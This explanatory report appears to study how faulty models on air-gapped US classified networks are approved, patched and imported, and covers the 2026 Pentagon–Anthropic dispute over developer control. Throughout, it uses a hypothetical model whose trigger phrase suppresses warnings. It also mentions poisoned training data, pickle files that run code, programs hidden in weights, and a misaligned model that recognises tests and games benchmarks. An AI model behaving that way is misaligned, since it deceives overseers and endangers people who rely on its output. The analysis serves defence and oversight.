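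Isolation makes escape much harder, but the model's work can still cause harm through the people who use it. If an analyst relies on a summary that leaves out a warning, a commander may act on it and cause harm far from the network. Claude was in use during operations in Iran, where a bad summary could have contributed to a bad decision even if the model had no connection to a weapon. If five later intelligence reports cite one that a model distorted, the error may look better supported than it is, and suspending the model won't correct any of them. Code written by the model can also do damage inside the network, and approved transfers may carry it to other networks.

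With a chatbot, the main protection against these harms is the user's judgement. Kahn, who studies automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much, worries that it may get worse just after a replacement. People who have learned to catch Claude's mistakes will keep looking for those mistakes while the new model makes different ones. Replacing a faulty model can therefore weaken human checking for a while, even if the new model is better.

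Kahn was also describing one model in March 2026. If the Pentagon lets a later model run programs or change files by itself, users will see fewer of its actions before they take effect. The air gap would still keep that model off the internet but would not protect the classified systems the model could reach.

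## Approval before a changed model may run

An agency can switch off a faulty model with its existing staff and equipment, but it also needs permission to run a repaired one. A system may operate on a US government network only after a named person, the authorizing official, has formally accepted its risk. This decision is called an authorization to operate, or ATO. According to an order by the U.S. Army (2025), only the authorizing official can accept security and privacy risks on an organization's behalf. This official typically oversees the system's budget or is responsible for the mission it supports, and so has reasons to keep a useful system running as well as to keep a risky one off the network.

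An authorization covers a whole system, including the model, servers, software, connections and procedures. Whether a new version of the model needs a new authorization decision therefore depends on how much it changes the rest of the system.

### How a system gets its authorization

The Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022) applies the Risk Management Framework, a procedure developed by the standards agency NIST, to defence systems.

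1. *Categorize the system.* Its owner estimates the harm if the information leaked, if someone altered it, or if it became unavailable.
2. *Select controls.* The owner chooses safeguards from a standard catalogue, such as login rules, encryption and activity logs. All defence systems follow the selection rules for national security systems, known as CNSSI 1253, whether or not they belong to that category.
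3. *Assess the controls.* Engineers install them and assessors check that they work.
4. *Authorize the system.* The authorizing official reads the results and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet go on a list of planned repairs.
5. *Monitor it.* Staff watch for new weaknesses and review the controls every year.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) lets owners of AI systems adapt the controls but requires them to follow the same steps. It also says that AI systems may change while in operation, for example when someone adds a new model.

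### Several approvals for one model

The analyst who asked for a summary of reports about a foreign port used a model in Amazon's cloud, through Palantir's program, on an agency's network. Each of these layers can need its own approval.

The cloud needs approval first. For unclassified work, the federal FedRAMP programme lets many agencies rely on one assessment, and FedRAMP High covers the most sensitive unclassified data. The Pentagon can build on a FedRAMP assessment or start its own, according to its *Cybersecurity Reciprocity Playbook* (2024). DISA, the Pentagon's network agency, then issues a provisional authorization, which shows that the cloud is suitable for data up to a certain impact level. An agency still has to authorize its own use of the cloud.

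The integrator's program, the next layer, can inherit controls from the cloud beneath it, so assessors don't have to inspect the locks and encryption again. They concentrate on what the program adds, such as user accounts and database connections. The agency's authorizing official then accepts the risk of the whole arrangement.

Intelligence agencies manage risk and accredit their systems under separate rules, set out in Intelligence Community Directive 503 under the authority of the Director of National Intelligence. The Department of War's new software instruction, *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), does not change that authority. A model approved for a secret military network may therefore need another approval before it can run on a top-secret intelligence network, even if the same company operates the clouds on both.

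Models do not all obtain these approvals in order from lowest to highest. Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, but it received FedRAMP High and level 4 and 5 authorization only in June 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. After 18 months of vetting, Anthropic also obtained a top-secret facility clearance, which allows a company to support classified projects. That clearance applies to the company, so Anthropic would not need a new one each time it retrained Claude.

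A change to the weights can still trigger reviews by the cloud provider, the integrator and the agency. If each review took two weeks, approving a fix would take six weeks if the reviews ran one after another, but could take two if the reviewers tested the same copy together and shared the results.

### When new weights are a significant change

NIST defines a significant change as one "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system", in the wording that FedRAMP quotes. The definition doesn't mention model weights. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) is more specific and sorts changes to a cloud service into three main types:

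- *Routine recurring changes* are ordinary maintenance, such as regular patches. The provider doesn't have to notify anyone.
- *Adaptive changes* adjust an existing service. The provider notifies its government customers within 10 business days after finishing.
- *Transformative changes* alter the service's risks or what customers must do to use it safely. The provider gives notice 30 business days before starting and again 10 business days before, then reports afterwards.

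None of these normally requires the government's approval. Only a change to the service's certification class requires a new assessment.

Two of FedRAMP's examples concern AI. Adding models to an approved AI service is adaptive, provided that customers' data doesn't go to any new service. Adding an AI capability that affects federal data in a different way, such as by training on it, is transformative. Neither example covers repairing a model already in use. Retraining a model to repair it is more naturally read as adaptive, because it can change the model's answers to thousands of unrelated questions. A provider could argue that it is routine maintenance, which includes replacing a faulty component with "a better version of the exact same thing", since the retrained weights load on the same servers and receive the same data.

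| Change | Likely type | Notice to customers |
|---|---|---|
| Regular update to a filter | Routine | None |
| Corrected weights for the same model | Adaptive, possibly routine | Afterwards, if at all |
| Another model in an approved AI service | Adaptive | Afterwards |
| New training on an agency's data | Transformative | Before and afterwards |
| New outside service that receives an agency's data | Transformative | Before and afterwards |

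The first two rows are inferences from the general rules, and the other three follow FedRAMP's examples closely.

Under this scheme, changes to how a provider handles customer data matter much more than changes to how its model behaves. A provider could add a model that gives much worse advice and notify its customers afterwards, but it would probably have to give six weeks' notice before training a model on an agency's documents, even lightly.

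The provider also makes the first judgement about which type applies. FedRAMP's *RFC-0009 Significant Change Notification Technical Assistance*, a 2025 draft, made the provider "solely responsible" for it. Under the 2026 rules, providers must keep records of their reasoning for FedRAMP to inspect. FedRAMP can also require a provider under a corrective action plan to get approval in advance. A provider in a hurry has a reason to prefer the category with lighter requirements, and the main check on that choice comes after the change.

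FedRAMP covers unclassified services, so its examples aren't decisive for a secret or top-secret cloud. The general NIST definition applies to those clouds, and much depends on how the authorizing official interprets it. Corrected weights probably don't justify repeating the whole authorization if the model, servers and data access stay the same. If the update lets the model run programs or reach another database for the first time, it probably needs a new assessment, because the change affects the harm that a fault or an attacker could cause.

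A cautious official could still insist on approving every new set of weights. Under FedRAMP's older process, described in *Significant Changes*, providers analysed the security impact of a change, and only routine changes could proceed without an agency official's approval. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026), which announced the replacement process, called the old requirement one of the largest historical incentives for building separate government versions of cloud services. If providers must ask permission for each improvement, they have good reason to keep government customers on a copy that changes less often.

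An authorized model can keep running without a new signature even if it is faulty, but its replacement may need one. The Pentagon's AI guide adds to this imbalance. It doesn't apply retroactively to systems already in operation, but it says organizations should apply it when they update those systems, where feasible. Claude Gov, for example, was in use before the July 2025 version of the guide. An update can therefore create security work that the owner could otherwise postpone, though probably not for long, since the guide should also be part of the annual review.

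### What the assessment tests

The model described earlier leaves out a report's most important warning when its input contains a certain phrase. It would still pass if assessors tested only whether access is limited to cleared staff, whether the servers encrypt the reports and whether every question appears in a log.

The controls mostly concern the system around the model, partly by design. The Department of Defense guide sets no expectations for an AI system's performance and refers readers to a separate toolkit for responsible AI. Authorizing officials may also consider the results of other tests.

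The guide covers attacks on models, drawing on ATLAS, a catalogue of such attacks maintained by the research organization MITRE. MITRE's *SAFE-AI* lists poisoned training data and deceptive inputs among the threats, and warns that the origins of an AI model may be unclear. If an enemy had planted the phrase's effect during training, the fault would clearly be a security matter. But if the model had learned to omit warnings without an enemy's help, a security assessor might reasonably treat the fault as a performance problem and leave it to someone else, even though the harm to a commander who misses the warning would be the same.

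Since 8 September 2026, a Department of War instruction has required each part of the department to set measurable benchmarks for every AI-enabled capability, verify the results before deployment and keep monitoring them in operation. It covers national security systems under the department's authority. An authorizing official could use these results to decide whether corrected weights have changed the system's risk, which the official cannot learn from checking encryption and logins.

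The new rule's effectiveness still depends on which benchmarks are chosen. A test of 500 ordinary reports would not reveal the omission if none of them contained the phrase. A misaligned model that recognizes a test could meet every benchmark. The instruction's paragraph on reliable AI also sets no consequence for a model that falls below its benchmark after deployment, so staff could record the decline and leave the model in use.

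Better tests also take time. A review that covers only the surrounding system can approve corrected weights quickly because little else in the system has changed, but it can approve a worse model just as quickly. Agreeing on behavioural tests before anything goes wrong is probably the most useful preparation, so that nobody has to design them while a faulty model is running.

### Reciprocity and continuous authorization

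Reciprocity means that one official relies on another's assessment instead of repeating it. The Pentagon's September instruction directs authorizing officials to accept standard, machine-readable evidence for this purpose. If one agency has tested corrected weights on a secret cloud, other agencies could use its results, but each would still have to decide whether the risk was acceptable for its own work. An agency that uses the model to translate newspapers might accept a fault that would be intolerable in a targeting tool.

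Under continuous authorization, the authorizing official approves a controlled process for making changes, and changes that stay within its limits don't each need a full new authorization. The U.S. Army's *Army Transition to Continuous Authority to Operate* (2024) requires an existing authority to operate, certified tools for building and releasing software, and continuous monitoring. The official approves thresholds for the monitoring data, and dashboards show whether the system is within them.

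Automation can greatly shorten approval for ordinary software. Wills (2026), in *ArCTIC platform reduces program authorization time from months to hours*, reports that a one-line code change once held up an Army contact-tracing app in a six-month security review. An Army team then built automated checks that cut approval from seven months to an average of two hours, with the automated assessment taking about five minutes. In October 2026, the Army launched a similar service for commercial software, Project Gatekeeper. Some vendors' reviews had previously taken six to eight months or longer, and the Army claims that evaluation can now take minutes, according to MeriTalk's *Army Launches Project Gatekeeper to Speed Commercial Software Cyber Reviews*. These figures come from the organizations that built or run the systems. The evaluation time also excludes the decision by the authorizing official,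 for whom Gatekeeper prepares evidence but does not accept risk, as MeriTalk's *Army’s Project Gatekeeper Aims to Speed AI-Assisted Software Approval* explains.

Model weights would probably not benefit as much. A code scanner can recognize known weaknesses in a program by their form, but no scanner can search a model's weights for the instruction to omit a warning. Automated checks can confirm that the file came from the developer and that nobody altered it on the way. To check how the model behaves, the system has to run it on test questions and compare the answers with approved thresholds. A continuous authorization that monitors only security logs would not detect the change in the summaries.

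### Emergency changes

During an emergency or incident, FedRAMP lets providers make any significant change, including a transformative one, without advance notice. They must supply the missing paperwork and complete the appropriate assessment afterwards. The exception covers removals as well as repairs, including the removal of a critical outside service that handles much of the customer's information, which would otherwise be treated as a transformative change.

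Defence software programmes can also release updates for cybersecurity vulnerabilities outside the normal schedule, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Software Acquisition*. This helps if attackers are exploiting the hidden phrase. It may not help if a model has simply begun to give bad advice, since there may be no vulnerability in the usual sense. FedRAMP advises providers to document their emergency procedures in advance. An agency with a classified model could do the same and specify that serious misbehaviour counts as an emergency, so that staff would not have to decide this during an incident.

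### How far the reforms have gone

FedRAMP's changes are the furthest along. It published its consolidated rules in June 2026, and they remain valid until the end of 2028. They also cover FedRAMP 20x, its redesigned approval process, which is moving from a pilot into formal rules. Providers could adopt the new notification system from July 2026, and existing services must follow it in 2027, with a grace period for some. Some providers may therefore still be asking for permission under the old rules.

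In September 2025 the Pentagon announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which MeriTalk's *DOD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* describes as a replacement for the Risk Management Framework. ExecutiveGov lists its ten principles, which include automation, reciprocity and continuous monitoring. But ten months later, the online library of the Pentagon's chief information officer still listed the instruction that establishes the old framework. Authorizing officials in 2026 therefore had new principles to follow while the old procedure was apparently still in force.

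The Software Fast Track initiative, also from 2025, was meant to speed up approval of commercial software by using better evidence about its components and security. The September 2026 instruction requires such evidence for all software on the Pentagon's networks. That should reduce repeated paperwork, but a list of a model's software components is little help in assessing its judgement.

### Why 35 days and 18 months can both be true

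After the Pentagon ordered Claude removed, Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. Another contractor expected recertification to take months, according to a Reuters report in Military Times. Yet GPT-5.2 reached Microsoft's secret and top-secret clouds 35 days after its public release.

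The two figures are for different jobs. Microsoft was only adding a model to an existing service, and its 35 days do not include any agency's approval. Saunders was talking about a replacement system, which may have new software, new connections and new controls to assess. Anthropic's 18 months of vetting were the time the government took to clear the company itself.

Defense Unicorns (2026), which sells software for isolated military networks, says that a traditional authorization takes 12 to 18 months. It claims that its product can cut this to as little as two weeks by placing applications in a cloud that the Army has already authorized. The company profits from making the traditional route look slow, and the two-week figure applies to levels 4 and 5, which are unclassified. Its explanation is still plausible, because assessors have much less to do when an application inherits most of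 its controls.

Approval for a corrected version of an existing model should take closer to the time in the 35-day case than to Saunders's estimate, provided the authorizing official accepts that the system around it is largely the same. Approval for a competitor's model may be similarly quick if the provider already offers it in the same cloud, but this is much less likely if an integrator has built its product around the faulty model. One of Reuters's sources said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven to replace Claude. Assessors may then have to examine the rebuilt parts as well as the new model.

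Agencies that can neither repair a model nor replace it within an authorized system therefore risk the longest delays. If Saunders is right, certifying a new system takes two to three times the 180 days that the Pentagon gave its components to remove Claude. An agency that began looking for a new system on the day of the order would have to obtain an exemption or work without a model for at least six months.

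## Carrying weights and patches across the air gap

Corrected weights start as a file on the developer's computers. Officials can't test or approve them for a classified network until someone moves that file across the air gap.

In the traditional sense, an air-gapped network has no link to the outside, and data enters only when a person carries it in. People now also use the term for networks with a few tightly controlled links, so *Cross-Domain Solutions* (2025), a guide from Waterfall Security, which sells such links, advises readers to ask what a speaker means by the term. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advertises "complete physical and network isolation" for its top-secret cloud but also runs a service that delivers data to its classified regions.

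A cross-domain solution is a controlled link that inspects data and passes it between networks of different classification. *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns against treating it as a single appliance that sits between two networks and eliminates the risk. In practice, a file passes through a series of checks on both sides of the boundary.

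### The route of one file

Suppose the developer has retrained the model that leaves out a report's most important warning when the report contains a certain phrase. Providers publish little about how they import models, but the designs of their transfer services suggest a route like this:

1. *Signing.* The developer computes a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one byte, and signs the hash with a secret key.
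2. *Scanning.* The cloud provider checks the signature on an unclassified computer and scans the file for malware.
3. *Transfer.* The file enters a cross-domain solution, or a designated person carries it in on approved media.
4. *Inspection.* Filters check the file's type, size and structure, and block anything they don't recognize.
5. *Receipt.* A computer on the classified side computes the hash again and compares it with the signed one.
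6. *Staging.* Staff store the weights apart from the live service and load them onto spare servers.
7. *Testing.* They check that the model now reports the warning, and that it hasn't become worse at anything else.
8. *Release.* The provider directs users' questions to the new weights and keeps the old ones in case it has to go back.

A file bound for a top-secret network may have to cross two boundaries, from unclassified to secret and from secret to top secret. The US Department of Defense's *Cross Domain (CD) Policy* (2015) suggests considering a different product at each boundary, which makes a single flaw less likely to compromise both.

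Carrying data by hand, known as "sneaker-net", is still common. *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* (Mohseni, 2025) describes how DISA's staff had to burn CDs to move software from unclassified to classified systems. In June 2025 the agency announced it could use a cross-domain solution from AWS instead. CDs are adequate for a small patch, but a terabyte of weights would fill about 1,500 of them.

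One solid-state drive can hold the same weights, but a computer can also write to the drive, so the drive could carry secrets out. Under the Pentagon's policy, the authorizing official or a delegate of a colonel's rank must approve the use of removable media for these transfers. Only designated staff may make the transfers, and they must mark and account for every item.

### How a data diode works

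A data diode is hardware that lets data travel in one direction only. An AWS white paper (2024, first published in 2021) describes a common design that joins two networks with a single strand of optical fibre. The sending end has a light source and the receiving end has only a light sensor. An attacker who controlled every computer on the receiving side still couldn't send anything back, because nothing there can put light into the fibre. A firewall gives weaker protection because it is software, and a flaw in it could let data out.

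The diode's main purpose is to keep secrets in. It doesn't stop harmful data from entering, so operators combine it with filters and malware scanners.

Most network software can't use a diode directly because it needs replies. When one computer sends a file to another over the internet, it first checks that the other is ready, and later it resends any piece that the other doesn't acknowledge. Across a diode, the first check gets no reply, so the transfer never starts. Engineers therefore put a relay on each side. The sending relay gives the sender the replies it needs and sends the data through the fibre. The receiving relay collects the data and opens a new connection to the destination. Owl Cyber Defense's *Learn About Cross Domain Solutions* describes this as terminating the protocol on one side and resuming it on the other.

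The receiving relay can't send back a request for a missing piece, so the sender has to allow for losses in advance. If the sender divides 1.05 terabytes of weights into 1.05 million one-megabyte pieces, and the link loses one piece in a million at random, the chance that every piece arrives is only about 35%. If the sender transmits everything twice, the chance of losing both copies of at least one piece is about one in a million. Error-correcting codes can give similar protection with much less extra data. If the hash still doesn't match on arrival, a person may have to ask the sender to resend the weights.

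Other routine online exchanges need substitutes. An update program normally checks an internet server for missing components. On a classified network, it needs a local copy of the server's catalogue, which staff have to keep importing. *Importing Patches to a Secure Network*, a case study by the vendor Nexor, describes a UK government agency that brings in patches through a diode. Signature checks have a similar problem, because the computer can't look up online whether the signer has reported a key stolen. If the network's list of withdrawn keys is a month old, the computer may accept a file signed with a key stolen three weeks ago.

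AWS offers its own version of this equipment as a cloud service called AWS Diode. The customer places a file in Amazon's ordinary storage service in one cloud, and Diode delivers it to another. Diode can move compiled code as well as documents, which makes it much better suited to software updates than a filter built for office files. The service may have changed, because AWS's *Connecting Cloud-to-Cloud Infrastructure* (2020), a web version of part of the white paper, now carries a notice that some of its content may be outdated.

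### Approval of the route

The transfer route needs approval as well as the file. An NSA office writes the security requirements for US cross-domain solutions, according to the NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* page. The requirements, which the office calls Raise the Bar, cover design, development, testing and deployment, and apply to every cross-domain solution that the US government operates, as Adam (2024) explains in a Pentagon briefing, *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*.

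The NSA distributes the full requirements through a restricted government site, so outsiders depend partly on vendors' descriptions. Owl Cyber Defense, one such vendor, says that developers must build each transfer and filtering function independently, so that an attacker who breaks one doesn't defeat the rest. The company's *A Brief Note on Raise the Bar and One-Way Transfer* adds that the requirements have made products more complex, which has affected cost, performance and procedures. According to Green Hills Software, another vendor, the White House ordered agencies in 2022 to report their progress towards meeting the requirements and any funding obstacles.

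Testing a new product against these requirements is slow. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *X-ARBITOR* page, that transfer system went through "months of rigorous" laboratory assessment before the NSA's office listed it as available to agencies. Adam estimates that building a cross-domain solution from scratch takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars.

An agency rarely has to do that for a model update. Pentagon policy directs components to use an existing shared service wherever one meets their needs, and a new customer can join without further approval if the service's configuration stays the same. Government cloud providers already operate some of these services. *Army Cross Domain Solution as a Service Policy* (2025) requires US Army units to request these services through a single office, which takes the requests to a committee. It excludes JWICS,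 where the Director of National Intelligence's separate rules apply.

Corrected weights can probably use the same configuration as the weights they replace, since their format and size are the same. A larger model may exceed the size limit, and a model in a new format may not match the filter's rules. AWS warns that such rules are cumbersome to change without affecting an existing authorization to operate. Adam lists separate tests for altered rule sets. A provider can avoid the delay of changing the rules during an incident by getting a generous size limit and the likely formats approved beforehand.

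A component with an urgent, mission-critical need can ask for interim approval of a cross-domain connection, which officials can grant within 24 to 48 hours if necessary. Fixing a faulty model that supports targeting would probably qualify, but fixing one that writes poor summaries might not. The approval covers only the connection, not the changed model.

Adam says operators must regularly patch the transfer equipment itself and get all patches from its vendor. Officials can order the equipment removed immediately if they find serious security problems. An agency with only one transfer route could then have a corrected model ready but no approved way to bring it onto the network.

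### Line speed and other delays

A fast link can move even a very large model in minutes, so size is probably not the main obstacle. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), each stored in one byte, takes up 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 trillion bits. A link that carries 10 billion bits a second would move it in 840 seconds, or 14 minutes. The table gives transfer times at several speeds, before any overhead, for this model and for a one-gigabyte adapter.

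| Link speed | Full weights, 1.05 terabytes | Adapter, 1 gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 14 minutes | Under 1 second |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2 hours 20 minutes | 8 seconds |
| 100 megabits per second | 23 hours 20 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.7 days | About 13 minutes |

Line speed is seldom the main cause of delay between data centres. Even at 1 gigabit a second, sending the weights would take less than 0.3% of the 35 days that GPT-5.2 took to reach Microsoft's classified clouds. Line speed can be the main cause of delay for ships, vehicles and remote posts with poor connections. A ship with a 10-megabit link might get the weights sooner if someone brought a drive aboard.

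Size limits can be a bigger problem. Waterfall says content filters typically allow only small files through. If a filter accepted at most one gigabyte, the provider would have to split the weights into 1,050 pieces. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each would need 87.5 hours, about 11 working days, and would see only numbers. An operator that expects to import models can avoid this poor use of the reviewer's time by setting up a route that doesn't require the review.

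Malware scanning takes longer than the transfer, but probably not much longer. Waterfall says operators commonly use at least four vendors' scanners, and up to 20 at sensitive sites. A scanner that reads 100 megabytes a second would need almost three hours for the whole file. Twenty of them would take about the same time in parallel, or more than two days one after another.

Queueing delays are harder to assess. OPSWAT claims that important data sits in a queue while analysts wait for release decisions, but it sells transfer products, so its claim is weak evidence of how long the waits are. Queueing is also the easiest delay to remove in an emergency, because a supervisor can move the urgent file to the front.

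Testing inside the network is probably slower than any of these. The weights alone would fill 14 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the model needs more memory while it answers questions. If the region has no spare chips, staff must take some from the live service or wait. They must also repeat some of the developer's tests, because the classified servers and software may differ from the developer's.

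Moving corrected weights across an existing route could plausibly take a day or two, and most of the remaining time would go to testing and approval. For the first model on a new route, approving the route could take longer than everything else.

### Why filters cannot judge weights

A content filter needs a definition of what a permitted file looks like. It can check that a spreadsheet stays within a row limit, or that a text file contains only ordinary characters. Waterfall gives "arbitrary binary data" as an example of what such a filter should reject, and a file of weights looks like that. Almost any sequence of bytes is a valid set of numbers, so a filter has no obvious way to detect wrong weights.

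Stricter systems take a document apart and build a new one from the parts they recognize as harmless. This works for a report with text and pictures. Copying every number in a weights file, however, would remove nothing, and changing some of the numbers would produce a slightly different model whose hash no longer matched the developer's signature.

The file's format does matter, however, because some formats can run code when a program opens them. Python's pickle format, which engineers have often used for models, stores instructions for rebuilding an object. An attacker can add an instruction that starts another program, and a server that loads the file will carry it out. This could give the attacker's code access to classified files before the model answers any questions.

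Other formats hold only numbers and a description of how they are arranged. In the widely used safetensors format, a short header lists the name, type, size and position of each block of numbers, and the numbers follow. The file contains no instructions for the loading program to carry out. A filter can check that the blocks don't overlap, that their sizes add up to the length of the file, and that the arrangement matches the previous version. The example model's numbers must occupy exactly 1.05 terabytes, so the filter would detect a program added to the end.

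Operators should therefore accept weights only in a format of this kind and have anything else converted before it reaches the border. The delivery can still be unsafe, because a new model may need a new version of the serving software, which is code that has to run. Some models also come with their own loading program, and a safe weights format gives little protection if staff run that program without reading it. An attacker could even hide a program in the least significant digits of the weights, although it would do nothing until another program extracted and ran it.

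None of these checks detects bad behaviour. The faulty model and the corrected one have the same parameter count, header and file size, so a filter would pass both.

### What a hash proves

Comparing hashes shows whether two files are identical. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint. If the fingerprint computed inside the network matches the developer's, the weights arrived intact.

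Comparing hashes won't reveal a substitution if someone replaced both the weights and the developer's accompanying hash on the way. A digital signature prevents this because only the holder of the secret key can sign a new hash. OPSWAT's *Sending Logs, Alerts, and Telemetry Through a Data Diode* describes a signature made before a transfer as proof of origin and integrity. The receiving network must already hold the matching public key, which it should obtain by a separate route.

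A valid signature is not evidence that a model behaves well. If an enemy had poisoned the training data so that a particular phrase suppressed warnings, the developer would have signed the model without knowing it, and the signature would have been genuine. The same is true of a model that became misaligned by accident.

If someone reports a fault and the developer publishes the hashes of the affected versions, staff inside the network can also use hashes to check whether they have one of those versions, without relying on product names. But providers sometimes convert weights to a more compact number format to run faster on particular chips. The converted file has a different hash but very likely the same fault, so the provider needs to record which original each converted copy came from.

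### Getting evidence out

The developer can repair a fault discovered inside the network only if someone sends a description of it out across the air gap.

A diode that brings data into a network can't carry reports about a model out. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Gateways* (2026) requires cross-domain solutions on secret and top-secret networks to have isolated paths for the two directions, with independent checks on each. The US Army's policy covers cloud services that move data in either direction between classification levels. An agency may therefore have a good way to import models but no convenient way to export reports about them.

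Moving evidence out of the network also requires a decision about what may leave, in addition to a route. Pentagon policy requires staff to mark and protect transferred information correctly, so someone has to review its classification.

| Evidence | What the developer could do with it | Main obstacle to release |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and hash | Check whether it already knows of the fault | May confirm which model the agency uses |
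| Number of failures | Judge how serious the fault is | May show how much the agency uses the model |
| Unclassified test that reproduces the fault | Find the cause and test a repair | Someone inside has to write it and show that it works |
| Original question, documents and answer | Investigate the actual failure | Usually classified |
| Weights that the agency has fine-tuned | Examine the altered model | May contain classified training data |

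The unclassified test is usually the best option. An engineer inside the network could put the phrase into an invented newspaper article about a port, confirm that the model still leaves out the warning, and ask a reviewer to release the article. The developer could then reproduce the fault without seeing any intelligence.

Sometimes the phrase itself is secret. If a foreign government hid it in a document that US intelligence intercepted, releasing the phrase could reveal the interception. The engineer could look for another phrase with the same effect, but there may not be one.

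Reviewers also have good reason to be cautious. The Pentagon's policy states that staff may face criminal prosecution even for inadvertently sending protected information to unauthorized people. A reviewer who holds back a harmless report faces no comparable penalty, though the model may keep failing as a result. Getting a two-page fault report out of the network could easily take longer than bringing in a terabyte of weights.

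Fine-tuned weights are the hardest to release. Models can memorize parts of their training data, and no filter can reliably find memorized classified text in the weights. An agency that has trained a model on secret documents should therefore assume that the weights are secret too. If that training causes a fault, the agency can't send the model back to the developer for diagnosis.

The developer can instead send an engineer with the right clearance to study the model inside the network. This avoids the outward transfer, but the engineer can't describe a classified phrase to uncleared colleagues afterwards. The engineer may therefore find the fault but be unable to explain it to the team that retrains the model, unless that team is also cleared and has a secure place to work.

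## What the developer can see and change after delivery

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought in court over whether the company kept control of Claude after delivering it, and news reports often reduced the question to whether Anthropic had a "kill switch". That phrase confuses four powers:

- *seeing* how people use the model and how it answers
- *altering* the model or its safeguards
- *stopping* it
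- *withholding* the next version.

A developer can have one of these powers without the others. It might receive usage reports from a model it can't change, or refuse to supply a successor to a model it can't stop. The table compares Anthropic's powers over its commercial service with its powers over Claude Gov.

| Power | Commercial service | Claude Gov on a classified network |
|---|---|---|
| See | Anthropic's software detects some harmful activity as it happens | Anthropic sees neither the prompts nor the monitor's scores |
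| Alter | Anthropic changes the model or its filters | Anthropic offers a new model, and the Pentagon decides whether to use it |
| Stop | Anthropic can cut off access | Only the government or its contractors can |
| Withhold the next version | Anthropic decides | Anthropic decides, unless the government compels it to supply |

Most of the evidence about Claude Gov comes from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. In its August 2026 ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated his account of Anthropic's access as undisputed. This means the other side offered no evidence against it, which is weaker confirmation than an independent engineer's inspection of the servers. The account is still fairly strong evidence, because the Pentagon could examine its own systems and had a strong reason to tell the court about any back door.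 The Pentagon had begun auditing its Anthropic software for malicious or unintended intrusions, and it never claimed that the audit had found any.

### Seeing how the model is used

Anthropic can't view the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov's monitor records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't read the scores either.

Anthropic would probably learn little about misalignment from the scores anyway, because the monitor scores users' requests, not the model's answers, where a misaligned model's faults appear. A request to summarize the week's reports about a foreign port is harmless, so it should get a low score even if the summary leaves out the most important warning.

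The court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". If a Pentagon user broke it, Anthropic would find out only if somebody told the company.

A developer sometimes learns about its model's use through contact with a supplier. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told the court that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation in a conversation with one of the Pentagon's software suppliers. *When the Court Said Orwellian*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a Foreign Policy report that links the incident to Claude's use in Venezuela through Palantir. The court record doesn't show whether the executive doubted Claude's competence, the operation's legality or something else. Michael identified no attempt to stop the use, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to it.

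Michael nevertheless listed the question among his reasons for treating Anthropic as a security risk. This sets a bad precedent for safety. A developer that can't observe its model has to ask customers how they use it and whether it works, and other developers now have a reason not to ask.

### Altering the model

According to Ramasamy, a deployed model is static. Answering questions doesn't change its weights, and Anthropic has no access through which to change them. Michael had warned of "drift", in which Claude might "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic. A static model can seem to get worse, for example because its knowledge goes out of date or a contractor rewrites its standing instructions, but neither results from Anthropic feeding it new data.

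Ramasamy also said that Anthropic can't update Claude the way companies update ordinary software. It has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one. The cloud provider and the Pentagon then test the new model, and no one can use it until the Pentagon approves it.

Anthropic still has considerable influence before delivery. If it trains a model to refuse a task, the refusal is built into the weights and works without a connection to the company. A federal appeals court in Washington relied on this influence when it upheld a separate Pentagon ban in September 2026. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His concern is compatible with Ramasamy's account, because a company can shape a model during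 training and still have no access to it afterwards.

### Stopping the model

Ramasamy said Anthropic can't shut down a deployed model. Anthropic could act alone when it disabled its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for all users in June, but it would have to persuade the government or a government contractor to shut down Claude Gov on a classified network.

Michael also claimed that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later traced this to a negotiating meeting on 4 December 2025 where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get permission for any exception to its two remaining prohibitions. These covered mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

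Even by Michael's account, Anthropic was asking for a contractual right rather than a technical means of blocking use. If the Pentagon had gone ahead without calling, nothing outside the model would have stopped Claude from answering. Anthropic might have had a claim for breach of contract, but only if it found out. A commander could reasonably object to having to call a company during an operation, but that objection concerns the contract's terms rather than the software.

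### How far the government retreated

Michael, who had also been negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote the Pentagon's original assessment, a four-page memorandum dated 2 March 2026. He warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and that the Pentagon would "be forced to operate a black box controlled by a hostile party". He didn't explain how Anthropic could technically do this, and the court found no explanation elsewhere in the government's records.

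The government then changed its case in stages:

- On 17 March, Michael told the court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation.
- On 24 March, he filed a second declaration that dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from model updates.
- In later filings, the government's lawyers wrote that real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern". They said the threat was "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a new version before delivering it.

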